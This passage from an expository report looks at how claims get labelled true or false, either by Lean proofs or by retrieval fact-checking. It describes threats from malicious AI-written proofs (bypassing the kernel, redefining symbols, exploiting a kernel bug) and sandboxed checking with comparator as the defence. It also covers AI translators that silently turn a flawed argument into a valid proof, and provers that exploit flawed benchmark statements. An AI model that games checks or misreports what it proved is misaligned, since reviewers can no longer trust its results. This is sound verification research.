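Better provers and more computing time can raise coverage, but no proof search can bring it to 100% for mathematics as a whole. This limit follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

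Some true claims can be neither proved nor disproved in Lean, assuming that Lean proves no false claims about programs stopping. Someone can write "This program eventually stops" as a claim in Lean, and if the program does stop, a record of its run can serve as a proof. If Lean also had a proof for every program that runs forever, one could find out whether any given program stops by going through all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards, until one showed either that it stops or that it doesn't. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. So some programs run forever and have no proof in Lean that they do. Lean can't prove that they stop either, since that would be false, so the search would never find a proof either way.

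Kurt Gödel proved the underlying result, the incompleteness theorem, in 1931. In its modern form, it applies to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Some arithmetic statements in such a system can be neither proved nor refuted.

Turing's result also means that no program can reliably separate claims that have no proof from claims whose proofs are hard to find. A program that could do this could also determine whether any given program stops, by checking whether "this program eventually stops" has a proof. An "undecided" label therefore can't always come with the reason no proof was found.

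Switching from Lean to ordinary set theory would not help with most such claims, because Lean can prove every statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can prove exactly the same statements of this kind as ZFC extended by the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" sets exist. These sets are so large that ZFC alone can't prove there are any.

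The best-known claim that Lean cannot settle is the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off one-to-one with either the natural numbers or all the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can neither refute nor prove it, and assuming the additional large sets doesn't change that.

Claims like these are probably rare in the exercises and competition problems that language models usually attempt, where time limits and missing definitions are likely to matter more. For some kinds of claim, such as those about whole numbers that involve only addition and comparison, a program can always determine whether the claim is true, though this may take a very long time.

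### What each check rules out

The procedure also needs a way to check that an apparent proof is genuine. The latest Lean Language Reference, for version 4.37, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The right check depends on whether the proof's author is honest or malicious. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, while a malicious one tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends a strict checker called comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which would include nearly all the proofs in an automatic labelling system.

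| Check | What it rules out | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Unfinished proofs, a `sorry` in this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | The imported files and their axioms |
| List of axioms | A `sorry` or custom axiom anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | That the stored files are well formed and no library is cunningly malicious |
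| comparator | Changed statements, deliberately deceptive proofs | The statement file, the comparator program and its sandbox |
| comparator with several kernels | A bug in some of the kernels but not in all | Lean's logic, and that no one bug affects every kernel |

In the editor, check marks appear next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. An automatic system gets the same assurance when the file compiles without errors or warnings. But the check marks still appear if the proof uses a theorem from another file whose own proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by tracing everything the proof depends on. For an ordinary proof, it should list nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

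A Lean file can also contain programs, and a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. However, Lean has to build the file first, which can run any code the author put in it. If that code has tampered with the computer, the results of later checks can't be trusted.

Comparator avoids this problem by keeping the task separate from the solution. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox meant to keep hostile code away from the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as data and checks it outside the sandbox. The solution passes only if its statement and every definition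 the statement relies on match the challenge exactly, and its proof uses only permitted axioms.

The comparison of definitions matters because Lean lets users change the meaning of familiar symbols. The Lean community warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers or their operations and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator would reject the proof because its definitions differ from those in the challenge.

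A labelling system would need one challenge file for *P* and another for ¬*P*, and the prover should not be able to edit either. Comparator can't check whether a challenge is faithful to the original claim. If the challenge used the bad translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, the refutation would pass every check in the table. Reading a challenge can also be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous geometry problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

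### Independent kernels

Comparator's `--paranoid` option checks the proof with several kernels, which protects against bugs like one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), that bug let a malicious program prove any statement, even under comparator.

Lean now comes with five kernels. One is the official kernel, and independent developers wrote two others, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. The remaining two, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs about their own behaviour. De Moura explains that Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that whatever it accepts is consistent with set theory. If set theory is itself consistent and the official Lean kernel checked that proof correctly, no programming error in con-leche can make it accept a proof of a contradiction.

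A compiler bug could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. To reduce this risk, its developers translated it into Rust as con-ron and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both languages to let the same bad proof through. More kernels are available outside the standard package. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena.

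Running several checks is practical even for enormous proofs. On the day an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that three additional kernels had accepted it, one in under 28 minutes.

### Proofs that trust the compiler

Some proofs consist mainly of calculation, which the kernel does slowly. *Native evaluation* is faster because Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and adds the result as an axiom. An example in Lean's *Axioms* uses this method to prove that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, without the kernel repeating the addition.

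Native evaluation requires the user to trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. The user also has to trust the libraries, because a programmer can attach faster code to a definition. The compiler runs the faster code, while the kernel works from the original definition. If the two give different answers, someone could use the difference to prove a false statement. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics, whose code is fixed and vetted. A prover that can write its own code has more opportunity to look for a mismatch.

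Lean has recently made these proofs easier to audit. Older versions marked all of them with one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner announced in *Heads up* (February 2026) that Lean would instead record the result of each calculation as a separate axiom with `_native` in its name. The change arrived in March with version 4.29. A user who lists a proof's axioms can now see which results came from the compiler.

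The safest policy for a labelling system is to permit only the three standard axioms, so that comparator rejects any proof that uses native evaluation. This lowers coverage, because a claim whose only practical proof is a very large calculation stays undecided. A system could instead accept such proofs and record the extra axioms with the label, so that users can decide whether to trust the compiler.

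## How well retrieval labels agree with human labels

A retrieval pipeline's labels depend on a search engine and a language model, which both make mistakes, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed rules. Researchers usually test retrieval labels by having people label the same claims. Agreement ranges from almost complete to no higher than a pipeline could get by accepting every claim. Much of the difference comes from which claims are chosen and which people label them.

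### SAFE and the crowd workers

In 2024, Wei and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison, testing SAFE, which checks claims with repeated Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*.

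Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of hype, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". SAFE would have to beat professional fact-checkers to justify the term.

The human labels came from FActScore's biographies, so Song and colleagues question whether the result applies to other kinds of text. FActScore's annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, whereas SAFE searched the web, so some of the disagreements may reflect different evidence rather than better judgment by either.

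If the 100 disagreements were typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed (which nobody tested), then SAFE labeled 72% + 0.76 × 28% = 93% of the facts correctly. The annotators labeled at most 79% correctly.

Agreement and accuracy can differ in either direction. Suppose people label a fraction *h* of claims correctly, a verifier labels a fraction *v* correctly, there are only two possible labels, and the two sides make their mistakes independently. Then

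agreement = *hv* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*).

Human reviewers who are right 80% of the time would agree with a verifier that is right 90% of the time on only 74% of claims, and with a perfect verifier on only 80%. The 75% agreement that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader is therefore compatible with the grader being much more accurate than the human reviewers.

Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. If people mislabeled about 20% of claims, a verifier that repeated every human mistake would agree with them on 100% of claims and still be wrong about 20%. This is a risk when people and pipelines read the same inaccurate web pages. Planting errors in advance, as Huang and colleagues did, gives researchers some claims with known answers, but a planted error may be easier or harder to catch than a natural one.

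### Stronger human standards

Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. Two people who each accept 80% of claims at random will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two sets of labels would agree 68% of the time by chance and actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.5.

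Badshah and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between SAGE, their search agent for short answers, and the majority vote of three graduate researchers. The questions came from the public collections AmbigQA, whose questions are often ambiguous, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The table shows the results when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

| Evidence available to the judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
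|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results passed straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Three rounds, with the search engine Brave | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Three rounds, with the search engine Tavily | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Without search, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. For example, they accepted Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song for the TV series *Half & Half*, while SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels. On AmbigQA, the choice of search engine mattered about as much as the two extra rounds.

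The 0.91 needs some caution because the annotators saw each question's reference answer and judged whether the model's answer matched it. The test therefore mainly shows how well SAGE can reproduce an answer key. GPT-4 had the same key but reached a kappa of only 0.70 on the same answers, which is odd because SAGE did not have the key.

Badshah and colleagues also studied 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 32, the search found accurate evidence but the judge misinterpreted it or reasoned badly. SAGE misunderstood the question in 23 and lacked evidence in only 15. This analysis assumes that the human majority was always right.

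Experienced fact-checkers set a higher standard, but they often disagree with each other. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience labeled about 300 claims from AI answers about political news. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Experts in the same project agreed more on whether an answer was politically neutral, reaching 0.72.

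Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it justified "most".

Senior experts settled the disputes, and Wilde and colleagues compared the final labels with those of an AI judge that could search the web. The judge matched 74% of the final labels. Accepting every claim would have matched about 80%, because only about 20% of the test claims were unsupported, but it would have caught no errors. The published averages imply that the judge caught roughly three-quarters of the unsupported claims, and that the experts had accepted about half of the claims it rejected.

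Some of the judge's rejections were reasonable. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected but the experts had accepted, and found that 60% were wrong or open to serious doubt. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

The instructions explain part of the conflict. The experts could mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and they had to mark ambiguous claims true. Song and colleagues count inconclusive claims as unsupported when they score models. Two careful people following these different rules could therefore give the same claim opposite labels.

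The test claims were probably harder than usual. Wilde and colleagues' pipeline rejected more than a third of them, but it rejected an average of fewer than 5% of the claims in answers from four models released by spring 2026.

People agree much more when they only have to decide whether a given document supports a claim. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, two evaluators reached a kappa of 0.80 when checking 100 claims against their cited sources. Song and colleagues gave three annotators the same search results for 50 claims, and all three agreed on 41. High human agreement on support is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on truth.

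Research reports are a harder test for retrieval pipelines. Huang and colleagues tested four older pipelines on 621 claims from 15 AI-written reports, using labels that specialists had revised over three rounds of audits. SAFE matched 55.9% of the labels, VeriScore 52.5%, FIRE 58.5% and Factcheck-GPT 55.0%. About 59% of the claims were supported, so none of the four did better than labeling every claim as supported.

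SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. The older pipelines mostly use short search snippets, but the evidence for a technical claim may be spread across a whole paper. When these pipelines miss that evidence, they often label the claim unsupported.

Huang and colleagues' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, asks detailed questions about each document it finds. Using the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, it matched 83.4% of the labels and cost $1.16 per claim. The comparison may favour it, because versions of DeepFact-Eval had proposed changes to the labels in two of the three audit rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can adapt labels to the tendencies of the systems involved.

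### Mistakes in the human labels

Standard test collections contain enough bad labels to change which verifier looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. These examples test only the judging step, not retrieval, because the document is provided.

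Inspecting an example took about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to find suspicious labels. Four models labelled every example and explained their reasoning. In about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Model-based judges then assessed whether the explanations were complete, logical and well founded. Pairs of the researchers inspected the 344 examples that remained.

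They concluded that 117 of the original labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. In the other 68 examples, the models were wrong. The totals before and after correction imply that most of the wrong labels were changed from "unsupported" to "supported", so the original annotators seem mainly to have overlooked evidence.

Incomplete or indirect information in the document accounted for 38% of the ambiguous examples, unclear language for 30%, missing background knowledge for 20%, and rounding or numerical precision for 10%. One example of missing knowledge depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

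Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine systems as OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models overtook it. MiniCheck's macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported statements, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4. Part of MiniCheck's original advantage therefore came from matching human labels on these examples. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks follow different conventions for labeling them.

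Their method is itself biased, because it could detect a wrong label only if at least one of the four models disagreed with it. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models may behave similarly and so benefit from the corrections.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-examined DeepFact-Eval's apparent errors on two other benchmarks. The verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. An audit limited to disagreements can only raise a verifier's score, because it misses cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong label.

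Using AI to correct human labels can also introduce errors. In the first audit round of Huang and colleagues' study, the expert had been wrong and the AI right on 40 hidden claims, and the experts corrected themselves on 32 of them. On another 23 claims, the expert had been right and the AI wrong, and the experts switched to the wrong label on four of those.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

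A pipeline can give a wrong label because it didn't find the evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it found. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these causes in November 2026 by tracing the evidence for 293 claims through a pipeline. They took the claims from three standard tests:

- FEVER (100 claims) contains claims based on Wikipedia, which annotators labelled supported, refuted or "not enough information".
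- FEVER 2.0 (93 claims) uses the same labels for claims that people wrote to be difficult for automatic systems.
- AVeriTeC (100 claims) contains real-world claims with evidence from the web, and has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

The researchers ran the pipeline twice with the same nine-billion-parameter model. The first run searched small collections of evidence that the human annotators had used. The second searched a complete copy of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, the full set of archived web pages for each claim.

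| | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| Accuracy on AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |
| Errors on claims that had reference evidence | 62 | 90 |
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but left out of the final selection | 2 | 3 |
| Program failure | 4 | 2 |
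| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |

With the small collections, the judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so better searching could have fixed very few of the 62 errors. The most common error was to label a claim "not enough information" when the annotators had called it supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of the claims mislabeled this way. It did not reach a verdict on 15 of them, and the pipeline's automatic checks overrode its verdict on the other 18.

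The Labor Day claim described earlier is one of those 18. The judge reasoned correctly but gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning, and a check overruled that verdict. The judge made the same error on four other claims. A program that derived the verdict from the judge's assessments of the individual passages would have labelled all five claims correctly.

Another check, meant for claims about what someone had said, did more harm. It looked for words such as "declared", and it mistook the noun "states" for a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states. The check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which matched the human labels.

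On AVeriTeC, the checks together reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. Labelling every claim "refuted" would have scored 66%, but would have mislabelled every claim of the other three kinds.

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full collections, for different reasons on different tests. On the two Wikipedia tests, almost all of the loss was on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The pipeline matched 49 of those 65 labels with the small collections but only 14 with the full ones. In nearly every new disagreement, it called the claim supported or refuted.

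The researchers did not check whether the evidence justified those verdicts. The judge may have read too much into loosely related passages or found evidence that the annotators missed. The drop in accuracy therefore shows less agreement with the human labels, but not how many of the new labels were wrong.

On AVeriTeC, most errors coincided with missing evidence. The archive held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims that cited web pages. The pipeline labelled 13 of those 39 correctly, compared with 26 when it had the annotators' own short answers. The judge received passages from every cited page for only six claims. For AVeriTeC, "complete evidence" in the right-hand column means only that the judge saw some text from each cited page, which may not have included the relevant part.

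More searching did not recover the lost accuracy. A version that considered after each search whether it had enough evidence scored anywhere from two points below a single search to four points above it, depending on the test and the run. An agent that chose its own searches gained four points on FEVER and six on AVeriTeC but lost five on FEVER 2.0. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search 55.7%, although the agent made almost nine model calls per claim.

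Differences of a few points mean little here. When the researchers repeated the single search with the full collections, the judge received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. They also used only one small model for the search experiments, and a larger model might make better use of extra searches. They had worked with the same 293 claims while developing the system.

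*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) examined 250 errors by a pipeline that searched Wikipedia and instead identified failed retrieval as the main cause, especially passages about the wrong person or thing. This fits the AVeriTeC results with full collections better than the results with small ones. Whether a pipeline needs better search or better judgement seems to depend largely on how hard the evidence is to find.

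### How many claims a search can settle

Coverage depends first on how much of a response is checkable. Song and colleagues' extractor found 0.92 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's responses to ordinary user requests, 1.71 in explanations for lay readers, and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books.

People could settle about three-fifths of the claims they examined in both Song and colleagues' study and Niwa and colleagues' study. Excluding statements that were uncheckable in principle would raise the share in Niwa and colleagues' study to about 68%. If a pipeline settles a much larger share of similar claims, it has either found evidence that people missed or labeled claims without enough evidence.

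Longer lists of search results help only up to a point. In Song and colleagues' study, the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the tenth.

Benchmarks that leave out difficult claims can make coverage look higher than it is. Before their audit, Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of the examples they had collected because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or unverifiable on their own. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. Accuracy on the remaining examples doesn't measure accuracy on such statements.

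Retrieval is useful for checking recent claims because a model's memory may be out of date. Badshah and colleagues tested this with FreshQA, a question set that includes some questions whose answers change. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, its agreement with a GPT-4 grader that had the reference answers was 59% without search and 78% with SAGE, which uses search. SAGE still sometimes failed on recent events because little had appeared online about them.

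Obscure claims often stay undecided because the available pages don't identify the subject or don't cover every part of the claim. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim about an unnamed systematic review on nicotine, supposedly published in a certain journal in 2019. The annotators couldn't confirm the claim because they didn't know which review it meant.

Openly conflicting evidence was rare in the ordinary responses that Song and colleagues studied, but it is more common among the real-world claims in AVeriTeC, and pipelines handle it badly. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in AVeriTeC's second public competition scored above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Their own pipeline correctly labelled none of six conflicting claims when it used the small collections and one when it used the full collections.

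Claims that require an inference are difficult to label even when the evidence is available. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test with small collections, the judge was given a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film but did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. It also did not reject some claims from satirical or fabricated news sites, because the evidence didn't discuss the alleged events. In other cases it failed to divide two numbers to check a percentage. The annotators had accepted all of these inferences. Not inferring the film's genre is defensible, since a film can be both science fiction and horror, but failing to do the division is clearly an error.

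The choice of judge also affects coverage. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages for 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The number of claims labelled "not enough information" ranged from 17 for the nine-billion-parameter model to 82 for another. A 122-billion-parameter model from the same family as the first left 28 undecided, so greater size did not bring higher coverage. At least seven of the ten judges did not reach a decision on 26 claims, 15 of them from AVeriTeC. The researchers had not checked whether the passages contained enough evidence to decide these claims.

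## Whether formal statements say what was meant

Lean avoids many of the disagreements that affect retrieval pipelines, but its kernel can still check the wrong statement if the translation is bad. One example is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zeros. Several audits from 2026 measure how often translations are unfaithful. There is no mechanical test for faithfulness in general, so the audits rely on people and language models, both of which make mistakes.

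### Statements that compile but mean something else

The usual first test of a formal statement is whether it *compiles*, meaning that Lean can read it and its types fit together. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how many compiling statements are also faithful to the original. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, and had AI systems translate each into Lean without proving it. The researchers had no answer key, since a statement can have several faithful translations.

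They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, get a draft from a specialised model and read Lean's error messages. The agent's translations compiled for 198 of the statements (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also met the faithfulness threshold.

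People then checked the acceptance rule itself:

| What people reviewed | What they found |
|---|---|
| 70 of the agent's accepted translations | 67 were faithful (95.7%) |
| All 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the rule | 54 were unfaithful (80.6%) |
| 59 translations by another AI system, Aristotle | The rule matched the human majority on 54 (91.5%) |

The rule therefore rarely accepts a bad translation, but it rejects some good ones. The first two rows together imply that about 30% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful, so a labelling system that sent every compiling statement to a prover would have tried to prove the wrong claim that often.

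The human labels are imperfect too. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations. Zhang and colleagues later used Lean to show that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement was false.

Some of the agent's errors are hard to see. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's translation but doesn't contain the identity. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

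Another statement gave two conditions for a complex function to have a logarithm: it is never zero, and it turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition left out the loop, so that condition was always satisfied. The translation therefore implied that any function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane without zero. In both examples, a true claim became a false formal statement, which could lead to a false negative.

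Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more translations that the rule accepted, but also more that compiled and were rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling translations, of which the rule accepted 45. With access to error messages alone, it produced 203, of which the rule accepted 127. The number of compiling but rejected translations rose from 9 to 76 because the model could keep changing a statement until it compiled, even if its meaning changed. Across the versions of the agent that could read error messages, the rule accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. The need for many steps is therefore a good reason to distrust a translation that compiles.

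### When the judge makes most of the errors

The agent's results are already out of date. Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. About 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. The textbooks are public, so both newer models may have seen the statements in training.

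GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these rejections with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed them again. They found only four translation errors. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and 11 to defective textbook statements, and could not tell which of those two causes explained the remaining seven.

One of the four real errors came from a statement that counts the different groups of a given size. Lean attaches a standard multiplication to the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and Opus 5.5's translation accidentally used that multiplication instead of the ones it was supposed to compare. The statement therefore implied that there is only one group of each size, which is false for size 4.

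Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and on earlier translations the two-stage review had missed about one in six of the errors that people found. But we can identify some of the judge's mistakes without relying on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded two translations differently even though Lean could prove them equivalent.

A judge can become the main source of measured error without getting any worse, because the share of its rejections that are right, like a verifier's precision, depends on how many of the translations it receives are unfaithful. Suppose it rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 unfaithful translations and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 unfaithful translations and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections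 are right.

These unnecessary rejections mainly reduce how many claims get labels, since a program that rejects a good translation leaves the claim undecided. Accepting an unfaithful translation is more dangerous, and there is little evidence about how often the judge does this. Nobody reviewed the 378 translations by the newer models that GPT-5.2 accepted, so their overall error rate is unknown. The textbook statements also include no research-level mathematics.

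AI reviewers can be too lenient as well. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes Meta's announcement that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy, writing in a Lean community discussion, could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent wrote that the results the project had proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These informal comments on individual books show that AI review can fail badly on a large project, but they don't give an error rate for the whole library.

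### Defects in published benchmarks

Mistranslations also remain in the benchmarks used to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 published versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with about 10,000 problems in total. Their checking programs look for risky patterns. For example, when a program finds a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove that the second number is no larger than the first, and reports a warning if it can't.

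The programs reported 4,833 findings, but some may be harmless warnings or repeats of the same problem in different versions of a benchmark. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. Only 398 of the findings come with a machine-checked certificate, and 199 of those are axioms declared in ProverBench's files, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

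The defects take several forms:

- *Missing hypothesis.* An olympiad problem in CombiBench asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane occupy at least 1,991 different places. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint.
- *Vacuous premise.* Another CombiBench problem concerns an endless repeating string of letters whose shortest period is *N*. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period, but this included 0, and moving a string by zero places never changes it. No string could satisfy the premise, so Lean would accept any conclusion.
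- *Truncated subtraction.* A FormalMath problem asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, the quantity *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 4 − 24 is 0, so the quantity on day 2 is 180 and the correct answer becomes false.
- *Division by zero.* A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that (Σ*a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ)² ≤ (Σ*ja*ⱼ²)(Σ*b*ⱼ²/*j*), where *j* runs from 1 to *n*. The Lean version starts counting at 0, and Lean defines division by zero to give 0. With one term and *a* = *b* = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

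The maintainers have since corrected both CombiBench problems. The vacuous premise could have led to a false positive. The other three statements are false in Lean, so they could lead to false negatives.

A formal statement can omit a hypothesis and still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example is an exercise about finite-dimensional vector spaces whose Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". They call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the translation is just more general than the exercise. An auditor who compared only the wording would report a defect that could not cause a wrong label here.

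Defects can move a prover's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 ProofNet statements that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively, so the defects had been lowering their scores slightly. Other ProofNet statements were too weak, which made them easier to prove than the exercises they came from. When the researchers used a version that repaired these statements, the provers' pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's overall score may look reasonable even when many of its problems are wrong.

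A prover sometimes exposes these mistakes by exploiting them. The prover Aristotle proved a Lean version of Paul Erdős's published problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### False claims that come out true

Most tests of translation use true statements, but a verifier also has to recognise false ones. If a translator corrects an error without flagging it, the kernel checks the corrected claim and the error goes undetected. In *FaithformBench* (2026), Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues tested for this with 12,784 steps from worked solutions to mathematics problems. They also took steps that people had marked as valid and changed each one to make it invalid. A prover then tried to prove or refute every translation.

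A translation into a formal statement can be unfaithful in at least three ways. *Error induction* turns a valid step into a false formal statement, which leads to a false negative. *Silent correction* turns an invalid step into a true one, which leads to a false positive. *Semantic drift* changes the meaning without changing whether the statement is true, so the label is correct only by luck.

One valid step in the benchmark reasoned from 3ˣ = 5 to a conclusion containing the number 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step wrong. The translator Kimina made *x* a real number in the valid version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong conclusion could be proved from an impossible premise.

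All four specialised translators that Cornish and colleagues tested often corrected errors silently. Those that did best on valid steps were also the most likely to turn invalid steps into provable statements. A developer who tested translators only on true claims might therefore choose the one that produced the most false positives. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, silently corrected errors much less often.

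The method can detect error induction and silent correction without a human answer key. It misses semantic drift and cases that the prover can't settle, so it gives a minimum for the share of unfaithful translations. This minimum holds only if nearly all of the original steps are valid and nearly all of the altered ones are invalid.

### What a Lean proof leaves open about a written one

Silent correction also happens when an AI system translates a whole proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and then claimed that both factors were nonnegative, which is false when *x* is below 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

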